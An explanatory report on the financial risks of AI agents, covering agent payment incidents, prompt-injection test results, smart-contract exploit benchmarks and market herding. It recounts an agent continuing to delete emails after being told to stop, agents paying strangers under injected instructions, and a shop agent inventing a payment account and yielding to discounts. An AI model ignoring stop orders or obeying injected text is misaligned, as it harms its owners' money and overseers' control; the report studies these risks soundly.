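| Lost memory | After a restart, the agent pays last week's invoice again | A payment record outside the model shows that the invoice is settled |
| Misread goal | Told to avoid running out of printer paper, the agent buys ten years' supply | A person reviews unusual orders |
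| Faulty tool | A payment succeeds but the tool reports an error, so the agent tries again | The provider refuses to execute the same reference number twice |
| Prompt injection | A web page tells the agent to pay a fee to an unknown account | The payment software accepts only payees the user has approved |

A misread goal is the hardest of these to catch automatically. The order for printer paper has a real supplier, a correct price and a valid account number, so only someone who knows what the office needs would notice the mistake.

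An agent that loses memory can also lose its instructions. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long-running agents periodically replaces older history with a summary, a step called compaction. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI researcher Summer Yue describes asking an agent to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for her approval before deleting them. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting old emails and continued after she told it to stop. A spending limit stated only in the conversation could be lost in the same way.

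### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000 and let it trade. Strangers created a token named after the agent and sent its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and giving it to people who begged for money online.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained what went wrong in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. One of the agent's tool calls had a name over the model provider's 200-character limit. The provider then rejected every request containing that conversation, so Pash had to start a new one. The agent's saved notes survived but didn't mention the tokens from the strangers. Its software normally prompts it to save important facts before compacting the conversation, but the crash bypassed that step.

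The agent relearned its habit of giving tokens away by reading its old logs, but it did not relearn how many tokens it already held. When someone asked for about $320 for an uncle's medical treatment, it bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and then checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought all of them, and sent the entire balance.

Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives a different explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent a thousand times as many. Pash's version fits better because it explains why the transfer emptied the wallet, while a decimal error would have emptied it only by coincidence. But he is the only source for what happened inside the agent, and some traders wondered whether the episode was a publicity stunt.

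The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. Pash put them at $450,000, SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* at $441,000 and Finance Magnates at about $250,000. These figures multiply the number of tokens by a recent price, which assumes that buyers would take all 52 million at that price. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes and reportedly got around $40,000, or 9% of SolanaFloor's figure. Selling more slowly might have brought in more, since the price later rose, but $40,000 is the only figure that comes from an actual sale. Pash hadn't paid for most of the tokens. Publicity about the mistake increased trading in the token, which generated fees for the wallet, and within days the wallet held more than $300,000.

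The software around the model lost a fact the agent needed, and the model then guessed the size of its purchase from its balance. A simple script would have read the number from the purchase receipt and sent the right amount, even after a crash. A cap on each transfer would have limited the loss from either mistake.

### AIxbt, Grok and misplaced trust

AIxbt, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent about 55 ether to an attacker on 18 March 2025. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) put the loss at about $100,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* put it at about $106,200. Ether trades in large volumes, so the attacker could probably have sold it for close to the quoted value.

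It is less clear what failed. The agent's account posted that someone had "baited" it into sending the money. Its developer, known as rxbt, denied that anyone had tricked the agent and said a hacker had broken into a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* notes that the agent also put the loss at only 30 ether and later dropped its claim about being baited.

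The agent's posts are weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible explanation without seeing any record of what happened. The developer had better information but also a reason to defend the product, and The Block found no detailed technical account to settle the matter. If the developer is right, the dashboard's security failed, and a hacker with the same access could have stolen money from an ordinary trading program.

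In a newer case, the attacker apparently didn't need to break into anything. Bankrbot, a program that moves cryptocurrency in response to posts on the social network X, had automatically created a wallet for xAI's chatbot Grok. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to Bankr's founder, Grok's X account had sole control of the wallet and nobody at xAI managed it. In May 2026 an attacker sent the wallet a digital collectible that reportedly unlocked its transfer tools, then posted a coded message to Grok. Grok decoded the message in a public reply, and Bankrbot treated the reply as a command to pay.

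The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the 3 billion stolen tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr says about 80% of the funds have been returned, which would leave $30,000 to $40,000 in dispute at those prices.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* traces the loss to the connection between Grok and Bankrbot. Decoding a message is harmless by itself, but Bankrbot treated anything Grok published as an instruction from the wallet's owner, as if a bank carried out any payment order a customer read aloud. CryptoSlate couldn't examine the original message because it had been deleted, so the exact attack remains uncertain.

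An older case shows that telling a model not to pay is weak protection. In 2024 the developers of a game called Freysa gave an agent about $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it never to release the money. Players paid a fee for each attempt to persuade it to do so. One succeeded after 482 attempts and took about $47,000, according to PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say*. A security executive told PYMNTS that the safeguards in AI systems used in finance would have blocked the trick. That may be true of banks' own systems, but customers can connect other agents to their accounts.

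### Agents in bank accounts

In October 2026 Axios reported that large US banks had found unapproved agents operating in customers' accounts. In many cases the customers had given the agent their username and password (CBS News, *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*). Some agents acted independently of their users' instructions, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), and one senior official said banks had trouble telling an authorised agent from a rogue one.

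These reports are good evidence that agents can access money in bank accounts, but TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* points out that they don't establish any financial losses. Morgan Stanley had recorded no cases of rogue agents, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Romanian outlet Gândul in *Marile bănci din SUA blochează accesul agenților AI în conturile clienților*. Most of the coverage goes back to the one Axios report. Banks can't easily tell whether an odd transfer happened because the agent misbehaved or because the customer asked for it, so there could be more or fewer real errors than they think.

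Several banks responded by blocking outside agents or limiting them to viewing accounts. By November, JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Ally were warning customers that they might have to pay for an agent's mistakes, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). Citi changed its user agreement to make customers responsible for what their authorised agents do. Such terms don't automatically override federal consumer protection, so courts may still have to decide who pays. The brokerage Robinhood is more permissive. It offers agents separate accounts with spending limits and an off switch, but leaves the risk with the customer, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

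### Agents running shops and choosing sellers

Public incidents say little about how often agents lose money, because nobody reports the payments that go right. Experiments give a better idea.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people handled the physical work. It started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It sold metal cubes below cost, let staff talk it into discounts and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Much of the loss came from the model's willingness to please customers when its job was to make a profit, and none of it required hacking.

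In the second phase, which Anthropic reported on in December 2025, the business had newer models, better tools for tracking costs and a required procedure for checking prices, and it largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, so an agent that shares the first one's weaknesses is a poor substitute for an independent check. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tested a similar shop in their newsroom and persuaded its agent to give away the stock, and the shop lost more than $1,000.

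Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested how agents buy in a simulated market with no real money, typically with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with false credentials, invented reviews or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attacks, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent every payment to the dishonest seller under prompt injection. Even when the businesses were honest, agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. An agent with this bias can overpay on every purchase without making an error that a bank would notice.

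### How often prompt injection works

Prompt injection is hard to eliminate. Developers can label which text comes from the user and train the model to obey only that text, but training only makes the model more likely to do so. Most attacks on agents with tools are indirect, meaning the attacker puts the instruction in something the agent will read instead of sending it to the agent directly.

Three tests from 2026 measured success in different ways.

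| Test | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's public contest | Successful attempts by 464 human attackers on 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| LivePI | Successful attacks out of 169 prepared cases on each of five models | 10.7% to 29.6% |
| Zscaler | Models that paid after reading one real scam page | 4 of 26 |

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest covering tool use, coding and computer control, in which 8,648 of 272,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. Even 0.5% is a lot if attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts at the lowest rate and after eight at the highest. Real attempts aren't independent, since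 an attacker learns from failures and a model may resist every version of the same trick, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) gave an agent real test accounts for email and chat, and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. One of the attacks' five goals was to make the agent send cryptocurrency to the attacker. They tested five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5, GPT-5.3-Codex, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

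Instructions posted in a group chat worked on all five models in all 15 cases. Three of those cases were requests for cryptocurrency, so every model sent money to a stranger in the group who asked for it. On the least vulnerable model, 18 attacks succeeded overall (10.7%). Excluding the group chats, only three of 154 attacks worked on that model, or about 2%, compared with 35 of 154, or about 23%, on the most vulnerable model.

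The agent's software may partly explain the group-chat result. Zhao and colleagues note that this kind of software can pass outside messages to the model in a role that normally carries instructions. A better model would not fully fix this, because it can't reliably obey its owner if the software presents strangers' messages in the same way. The researchers also tested a filter together with a check on each tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the combination stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded and interrupted 1% of 899 harmless tool calls, though they warn that it isn't a universal defence.

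Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a scam the security company found on the live web. A page posed as software documentation and hid text telling agents to buy a $3 licence. Researchers tested 26 models in a sandbox, using an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit. Two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro paid. Zscaler sells protection against such attacks, and one page can't establish a general failure rate. The cryptocurrency address on the page had received payments, but for larger amounts than the page asked for, so they don't show that the scam had worked on agents. Stealing $1 million would take more than 333,000 payments of $3, although few owners would notice a missing $3.

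A signed spending mandate doesn't remove the problem either. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records a user's permission with a digital signature. Instructions hidden in product descriptions changed how the agent ranked the products. The attack happened before the signing, so the signature was valid even though the purchase wasn't what the user wanted.

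Newer models have replaced many of the models in these tests and may resist more attacks. Attackers also improve, so Gray Swan keeps repeating its contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026, with unintended financial transactions among the harms contestants try to cause.

### Knight Capital and what agents add

All the agent losses above are much smaller than one that involved no AI. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software for routing customers' orders to stock exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On that server, a signal meant for the new code activated an old, unused function. The function no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

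Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The firm was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. While the faulty trading continued, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which increased the losses.

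An AI agent would not make this kind of failure faster. Knight's software made roughly 1,500 trades a second. An agent that needs a second for each tool call could make only 2,700 calls in 45 minutes, and would have to lose about $170,000 per call to lose $460 million. However, an agent can write and start a script that trades much faster than the agent can through its own tool calls.

Agents add more ways to go wrong. Engineers could have found Knight's fault with a proper test, but an agent can pass its tests and still misread an unusual request or follow instructions in a stranger's text. An agent's mistakes can also look more reasonable than Knight's flood of orders, which any automatic limit on the firm's total position should have stopped. However, an agent assigned to read those 97 emails might have raised the alarm before trading began.

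A firm's capital is its assets minus its debts, which is how much it can lose before it becomes insolvent. An agent that can spend only the firm's spare cash will rarely lose more than the firm's capital. The danger is greater when the agent can trade on credit or move other people's money.

A trading agent's loss is roughly the size of its position multiplied by the percentage the price moves against it. A firm with $50 million of capital would lose all of it if its agent built a $1 billion position and the price moved 5% the wrong way. Knight's loss was about 7% of its combined positions. A firm can also fail before its capital is gone if it runs out of cash or its trading partners stop dealing with it. Knight needed $400 million from outside investors within days.

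Mistaken payments by an agent can make a payment company insolvent even if no asset price changes. Suppose a company has $10 million of capital and holds $500 million for its customers. If its agent irreversibly sends more than 2% of that customer money to the wrong people, the company owes its customers more than it can pay. Two mistaken payments at FedNow's $10 million limit would be enough, unless the company has insurance or the recipients send the money back.

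## Can AI agents steal on a scale that threatens the financial system?

Unlike someone who makes a payment by mistake, a thief can choose a rich target and a time when nobody is watching. People have stolen this way for years without AI agents, and two of the largest thefts show how much a skilled attacker can take and how much of that loss the financial system can absorb.

### What people have already stolen

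In February 2016 hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and sent 35 payment orders totalling about $951 million to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held part of its reserves. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million, and blocked the rest. A bank relaying a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka noticed a misspelt name, and Bangladesh Bank got that money back. The other $81 million, about 8.5% of what the thieves had tried to take, reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of it vanished through casinos.

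Luck played a part, because the Philippine bank branch was on Jupiter Street. "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions, and the match reportedly helped draw attention to the orders.

Hackers stole much more from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, draining about $1.5 billion from one of its wallets, according to *Prompt to Pwn* (2025), a study of AI attacks on smart contracts. The FBI blamed North Korea. No second bank checked the transfer, and two months later Bybit's chief executive said that less than 4% of the money had been frozen.

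Neither theft became a systemic event. Bangladesh Bank had roughly $28 billion in reserves, so losing the full $951 million would have reduced them by about 3%. Bybit's customers withdrew billions of dollars in the days after the theft, but the exchange borrowed from other cryptocurrency firms and kept paying out withdrawals. The Bybit theft exceeded California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, yet people outside cryptocurrency could easily have missed it. In both cases the loss fell on one institution that could cover it, and few banks depended on that institution for their own payments.

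To threaten the financial system, agents would have to steal far more than this, steal from many institutions at once, or steal from one that others can't operate without.

### What agents can steal in tests

The best evidence on AI theft comes from smart contracts, because they hold money directly and the code of many is public. Researchers typically choose a contract that thieves have already robbed and copy the blockchain as it stood just before the theft. An agent then looks for the flaw, writes a program that exploits it and runs the program on the copy, so no real money moves. The researchers count how much the agent gains.

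*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) introduces A1, a system that gives a language model tools for studying a smart contract and lets it revise a failed exploit attempt up to four times. An attempt cost between $0.01 and $3.59 on average, depending on the model. A1 exploited 17 of the 27 contracts (63%) drawn from VERITE, an established set. One contract accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million A1 took in total.

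In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, which they developed with Anthropic's support. They tested ten models on smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025, and counted each model's best of eight attempts.

OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec followed in February 2026 with EVMbench, which tests whether agents can find, fix and exploit 120 flaws from 40 past security audits. The theft test uses 24 of the flaws and scores agents by the share of the money they take. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, with 72%. In Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*, a Paradigm partner says the top models exploited less than 20% when work on the benchmark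 began.

A newer test, *CyberChainBench* (2026), makes agents fetch the code themselves, and about a quarter of the contracts have no readable version available. Its top agent used GPT-5.5 and cost $2.39 per case.

| Test | What the agents attacked | Success | Simulated proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, 2025 | 36 contracts | 26 robbed, six models combined | $9.33 million |
| SCONE-bench, December 2025 | 405 contracts | 207 robbed, ten models combined | $550.1 million |
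| EVMbench, February 2026 | 24 flaws | 72%, best model | Not scored in dollars |
| SCONE-bench, May 2026 | 12 contracts | 12 robbed, one model | $35 million |
| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 200 cases | 43.7%, best score | $57.4 million |

All 200 cases in CyberChainBench cost less than $500 to run, at $2.39 each. Comparing that cost with the $57.4 million overstates the return a thief could expect, because the researchers had already selected contracts with a flaw worth exploiting. A thief has to search through many sound contracts to find a flawed one.

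### Old flaws and new ones

Most of the $550 million in SCONE-bench comes from thefts that happened before the models' training data ended. The models may have read accounts of those thefts, and the money is already gone. On contracts that thieves robbed after the training data ended, the three strongest models took at most $4.6 million, less than 1% of the $550 million.

That smaller figure has since grown. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) updated the test with 12 contracts from which thefts came to light in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking $35 million, and the next-best model took about $20 million. The researchers estimate that the proceeds have recently doubled every 0.7 months, measured by model release date.

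The trend is a weaker guide to future thefts than it seems. In the 2025 version, two contracts supplied 92% of the money from the later thefts, so one rich contract can make a model look much more dangerous. In the new version, Mythos Preview has already robbed all 12 contracts, so a later model can beat it only by taking more from the same ones. Better hacking also doesn't add money to the contracts, and Xiao and colleagues found that the size of a theft depends mainly on how much money the contract holds and hardly at all on how complicated its code is.

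Agents did much worse in a less favourable set-up. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested five agents on 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, which none of the models could have read about. No agent managed a profitable theft in any of the 110 attempts, although in a separate test the best agent found 65% of the flaws. In many attempts, the agent spent its six hours reading code without settling on a plan, or gave up after repeated failures.

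The difference probably has several causes. SCONE-bench counts the best of eight attempts and gives agents the contract's code, balances and market information, much of which Peng and colleagues made agents gather themselves. Peng and colleagues also did not test Mythos Preview in early March, so the 110 failures are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now. In EVMbench, hints from people raised one agent's theft score from 65.2% to 95.7%, so a criminal who knows smart contracts well may get much more from an agent than these tests suggest.

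Tests on contracts with no known flaw come closer to real theft, and they show that agents can do more than repeat past attacks. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts. Both agents found two new flaws, which together were worth only $3,694. Another system, *EvoPoC* (2026), found 21 previously unknown flaws, and developers have acknowledged or repaired 16 of them.

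### What a thief would keep

GPT-5's search cost $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 in all, which works out to $1,738 for each flaw it found. Average proceeds were $1,847 per flaw, leaving a profit of $109. Stealing $1 billion would take more than 541,000 thefts of $1,847 each.

The average profit of $109 per flaw is an overestimate if rivals exploit some of the flaws first. An anonymous security researcher rescued the money at risk from one of the two flaws and returned it to its owners. A real attacker found the other flaw four days after the agents did and took about $1,000. If rivals get to half the flaws first, the average proceeds fall to about $924 per flaw and the thief loses about $815 per flaw. But the search is getting cheaper. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the same computing budget buys 3.4 times as many successful exploits as it did six months earlier. If the whole cost of the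 search fell by that factor, to about $511 per flaw, the thief would make a profit even if rivals got to half the flaws first.

Simulations also leave out obstacles that a real thief would face. SCONE-bench starts each agent with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars. A real thief would have to own or borrow whatever the theft required. The developers might be able to pause the contract, and a stablecoin issuer might freeze any proceeds held in its coins. To convert the rest into ordinary money, the thief usually has to go through an exchange. Marino and Juels describe exchanges as one of the few points where authorities can still intervene, because many must identify their customers. However, thieves can look for exchanges with lax checks.

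Agents in simulations don't always take all they could. A1's designers wanted it to prove that a flaw existed, not to maximise its proceeds, so it extracted only about $10,300 from a contract that lost $8.6 million in the real attack. Simulated figures can therefore greatly understate how much an agent could steal from the richest contracts.

A billion-dollar theft would have to come from a contract or wallet that holds a lot of money. Auditors scrutinize these the most, but in November 2025 an attacker still took more than $120 million from Balancer, an established trading service. So an agent could plausibly help steal $1 billion in cryptocurrency, which people have already done without one.

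The total is still small compared with the cost of a financial crisis. Gervais and Zhou estimate that smart contracts for lending, trading and other financial services hold about $111 billion. Even if all of it were stolen, the loss would be less than 2% of the lowest estimate of what the 2008 crisis cost the United States in lost output. An attack on the banking system, by contrast, could do that kind of damage.

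### Why officials called in the banks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software and combine them into complete attacks. The company held back a general release and gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. News reports citing unnamed sources said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had warned the heads of US banks about the model. The Bank of England arranged to discuss it with British banks. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, said that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", as Andy Bruce reported for Reuters.

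Officials were worried because banks share software and suppliers. An attacker who finds a flaw in a common program can use it against many banks at once. This danger is similar to that of a flaw in widely shared agent software, but it exists even if the banks don't use agents.

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* summarises tests of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The newest models completed both of AISI's harder simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had done. In another challenge, GPT-5.5 reverse-engineered a program in less than 11 minutes, a task that would take a human expert about 12 hours.

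The simulated networks had no active defenders to watch for intruders, cut off suspicious connections or change passwords during the attack. The Bank therefore concluded that the tests don't show that models can reliably attack well-defended targets without being noticed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics also point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and whose release didn't lead to a catastrophe. A few months without one are weak evidence, though, since a criminal needs time to plan a large theft and may not announce it.

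The spring tests are also out of date. In September, OpenAI gave a newer model the company's first Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI says this model can attack many well-defended systems, but the rating doesn't show whether the model could steal from a bank.

After breaking into a bank's network, an attacker still needs a payment order that passes the bank's own approval rules and the next bank's screening, an account to receive the money, and a way to move it on before anyone asks for it back. The Bangladesh Bank hackers had access to the right computers and sent orders in the right format, but other banks still stopped more than 90% of the money. An agent might do better at some of these steps. For example, it would be unlikely to misspell a name, a mistake that cost the hackers $20 million. But no published test has covered the whole theft, from the break-in to money the thief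 can spend.

An attack could threaten the financial system without any theft. The Bank describes three possible futures, and in each the main danger is disruption rather than theft. In the best one, defenders stay ahead, but constant repairs strain their staff and sometimes cause outages. In the middle one, large banks protect themselves well, but an attack on a smaller shared supplier, or on telecoms or energy, disrupts several of them at once. In the worst one, known flaws pile up faster than firms can fix them, and attacks disrupt payments, trading and settlement across the system. People might then lose confidence even in banks that were never attacked, because nobody could quickly tell which ones were safe.

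A gang that wants money has little reason to disrupt the financial system, since it needs working payment systems to get paid. But it could do so by accident, and a hostile government might do so deliberately.

### Can defenders repair software first?

Defenders can use the same models, and they have had a head start. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in one month, about 20 times its usual number. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, but it had reported only 1,596 of them (about 7%) to the software's maintainers.

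To repair a flaw, a bank has to confirm that it is real, work out which systems it affects, and write, test and install the fix without breaking anything. An attacker needs only one flaw that the bank has missed. Hurrying the repair is also risky. A badly installed software update cost Knight Capital more than $460 million.

The best agent configuration in CyberChainBench scored 43.7% at theft but only 23.4% at repair, which suggests that current models help attackers more. Results from EVMbench suggest a different explanation. Peng and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of that benchmark's flaws when told which part of the code was broken, so most of the difficulty lay in finding them. If so, an agent that gets better at finding flaws will also get better at fixing them, and the advantage will go to whichever side searches the code first.

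Financial incentives affect who looks for flaws in contracts. Gervais and Zhou compare a thief with a researcher who reports flaws for a reward, known as a bug bounty. They assume that each scan costs $3, that one contract in 1,000 has a flaw worth V dollars, and that each side has a 50% chance of reaching a flaw before the other.

thief's average profit per scan = 0.001 × V × ½ − $3

The thief breaks even when V is $6,000. The researcher receives only 10% of V as a bounty, so they break even when V is $60,000. Actual bounties can be much smaller than 10%. EvoPoC's developers say they helped secure $70.6 million and earned $2,900 in bounties, about 0.004% of that amount.

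This comparison leaves out the contract's owner, the defender with the most at stake. The owner doesn't need a bounty, because preventing a theft saves the whole amount. An owner who checks the code before launch also doesn't have to find the flaw before someone else does. With the same assumptions, a $3 scan that catches the flaw is worthwhile for any contract that will hold more than $3,000, as long as the repair is cheap. Owners therefore have a better reason to scan than thieves do, though many won't bother and some have abandoned their contracts. Xiao and colleagues couldn't reach the developers behind either of the flaws they found.

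Old smart contracts are the hardest to protect because their owners usually can't change the code, even when they know about a flaw. Banks can respond better to a warning because they can update their software, disconnect a system or delay a suspicious payment.

Banks may not have long to make repairs. The Bank of England cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that users can often remove their safeguards easily. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to 12 months. Large banks that have used the time to make repairs probably have the advantage for now. Small banks and suppliers with few security staff are more exposed, and a large bank may depend on one of them.

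### Whose agent is it?

An attacker's agent can steal money without being given access to it. The agents in these tests had no bank account or spending mandate from a victim and stole by exploiting bad code. Taking payment tools off the market wouldn't stop them, because an agent able to write programs could build its own tools for using a blockchain, as Marino and Juels point out. Criminals could also have an agent do the break-in and then move the money themselves. The risk of theft from smart contracts and bank networks therefore comes mostly from agents' ability to hack and from weaknesses in the targets. Both this risk and the risk of an attack that stops a payment system would exist even if no company had ever offered an agent a wallet.

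Tools that move money matter much more when an attacker turns a trusted agent against its owner, for example by prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to break into the bank, because the agent already has permission to pay. Its payments come from the usual account and may stay within the usual limits, so a bank has less reason to question them than the New York Fed had to question 35 large orders from Bangladesh. Without the payment tool, the same attack might still leak data or delete files, but it couldn't send money directly.

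How much the attacker can take depends on how much money the agent can access. For most people that is a small amount, but companies could give their agents access to far more. If 51 companies had treasury agents that could each send $20 million a day, and one flaw let an attacker control all of them, the loss could exceed $1 billion in a day. That is more than the Bangladesh Bank hackers tried to steal, and it would be possible only because the companies had allowed their agents to make payments.

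## Could trading agents that act alike crash a market?

A market can lose a large part of its value even when every trade is lawful and every agent does what its owner asked. The danger is herding, in which many market participants make the same trade at about the same time. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered herding in November 2026, and Business Quarter reports that the Committee thinks agents could strain markets even if each one works as intended.

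### How selling feeds on itself

Suppose 50 investment funds own the same shares and each lets an AI agent manage them. The agents might run on the same language model, read the same news service, or have the same instruction to cut their holdings when risk rises. Any of these can lead the agents to the same decision, so when bad news appears, all 50 try to sell within a minute.

When traders sell, the first buyer is often a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. It normally resells what it buys soon afterwards. When nearly everyone is selling, it can't do that, and it may suspect that the sellers know something it doesn't. It protects itself by lowering the price it offers, buying less or withdrawing. This reduces the market's liquidity, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price much, just when the sellers need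 it.

Borrowing makes this worse. Say each fund owns $100 million of shares and owes $80 million on them, and its lender requires the fund's own money to be at least 20% of the shares' value. If the price falls by 5%, the shares are worth $95 million and the fund's own money falls to $15 million, which is enough to hold only $75 million of shares. The lender then makes a margin call, a demand that the fund add money or reduce its position. If none of the 50 funds has spare cash, each has to sell $20 million of shares, or $1 billion in total.

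Whether the selling dies out depends on liquidity. If $1 billion of selling lowers the price by 2%, the funds face another margin call and have to sell a further $300 million, then about $80 million, and the selling soon stops. The original 5% fall grows to nearly 8%. But if market makers have withdrawn and the same $1 billion lowers the price by 10%, the funds then have to sell $1.5 billion, more than in the round before. In this example, the selling grows from round to round if each $1 billion sold lowers the price by more than about 6.7%.

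The lender's rule forces the sales in these later rounds, and it would force a human manager to sell too. Agents matter mainly if they sell together at the start more often than people would, or if market makers' agents all withdraw at once. Agents may also leave lenders and regulators less time to step in.

Something similar happened with fixed rules in October 1987, when many large US investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more as prices fall. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6% in one day, though economists still disagree about how much of that fall the strategy caused.

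### How much does similarity matter?

A short formula shows why it matters so much whether traders act alike. Let N be the number of traders and σ the typical size of one trader's net order, which can be a purchase or a sale. Let ρ be the correlation between any two traders' orders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then:

typical combined order = σ√(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

"Typical" here means the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The variance of the combined order has a term σ² for each of the N traders and a term ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of traders. Because there are far more pairs than traders, the pair terms soon make up most of the variance as N grows.

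| Correlation ρ | 100 traders | 10,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10σ | 100σ |
| 0.01 | 14σ | 1,005σ |
| 0.1 | 33σ | 3,164σ |
| 0.5 | 71σ | 7,071σ |
| 1 | 100σ | 10,000σ |

If σ is $1 million, 100 unrelated traders have a typical combined order of $10 million, because most of their buying and selling cancels out. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about $71 million, even though the traders have no more money than before. With 10,000 traders, a correlation of only 0.01, which would be hard to notice between any two of them, makes the combined order about ten times as large as it would be if they were unrelated.

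The formula leaves out the spiral of margin calls, and it assumes the correlation stays the same. In a crisis, correlations tend to rise because everyone is watching the same news and many lenders want their money back at once. Measurements from a quiet month would therefore understate the danger.

Human traders herd too. If the orders of 100 human fund managers have a correlation of 0.3, their typical combined order is 55σ, where σ is the typical size of one trader's order. Replacing them with agents that have a correlation of 0.1 would reduce it to 33σ. So to show that agents make markets more dangerous, we would need evidence that they resemble one another more than the people they replace do.

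AI agents might destabilize a market even if they make up only a small share of it. At a 2026 Atlanta Fed conference panel, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky described a model in which AI traders watch the whole market and adapt to what they see. In the model, once these traders make up about 6% of the market, or even less, it quickly starts to move in step and goes through a series of crises.

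The formula makes this result less surprising. If 600 out of 10,000 traders always trade identically and the rest are unrelated, the typical combined order rises from 100σ to about 608σ. With only 100 traders, however, the same 6% share raises it from 10σ to just 11.4σ. Kedrosky called his work purely experimental, and his 6% figure surely depends on how he built the model. It also can't be compared with the UK survey's figures, which measure shares of firms rather than shares of trading.

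### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 pm in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. According to the US market regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

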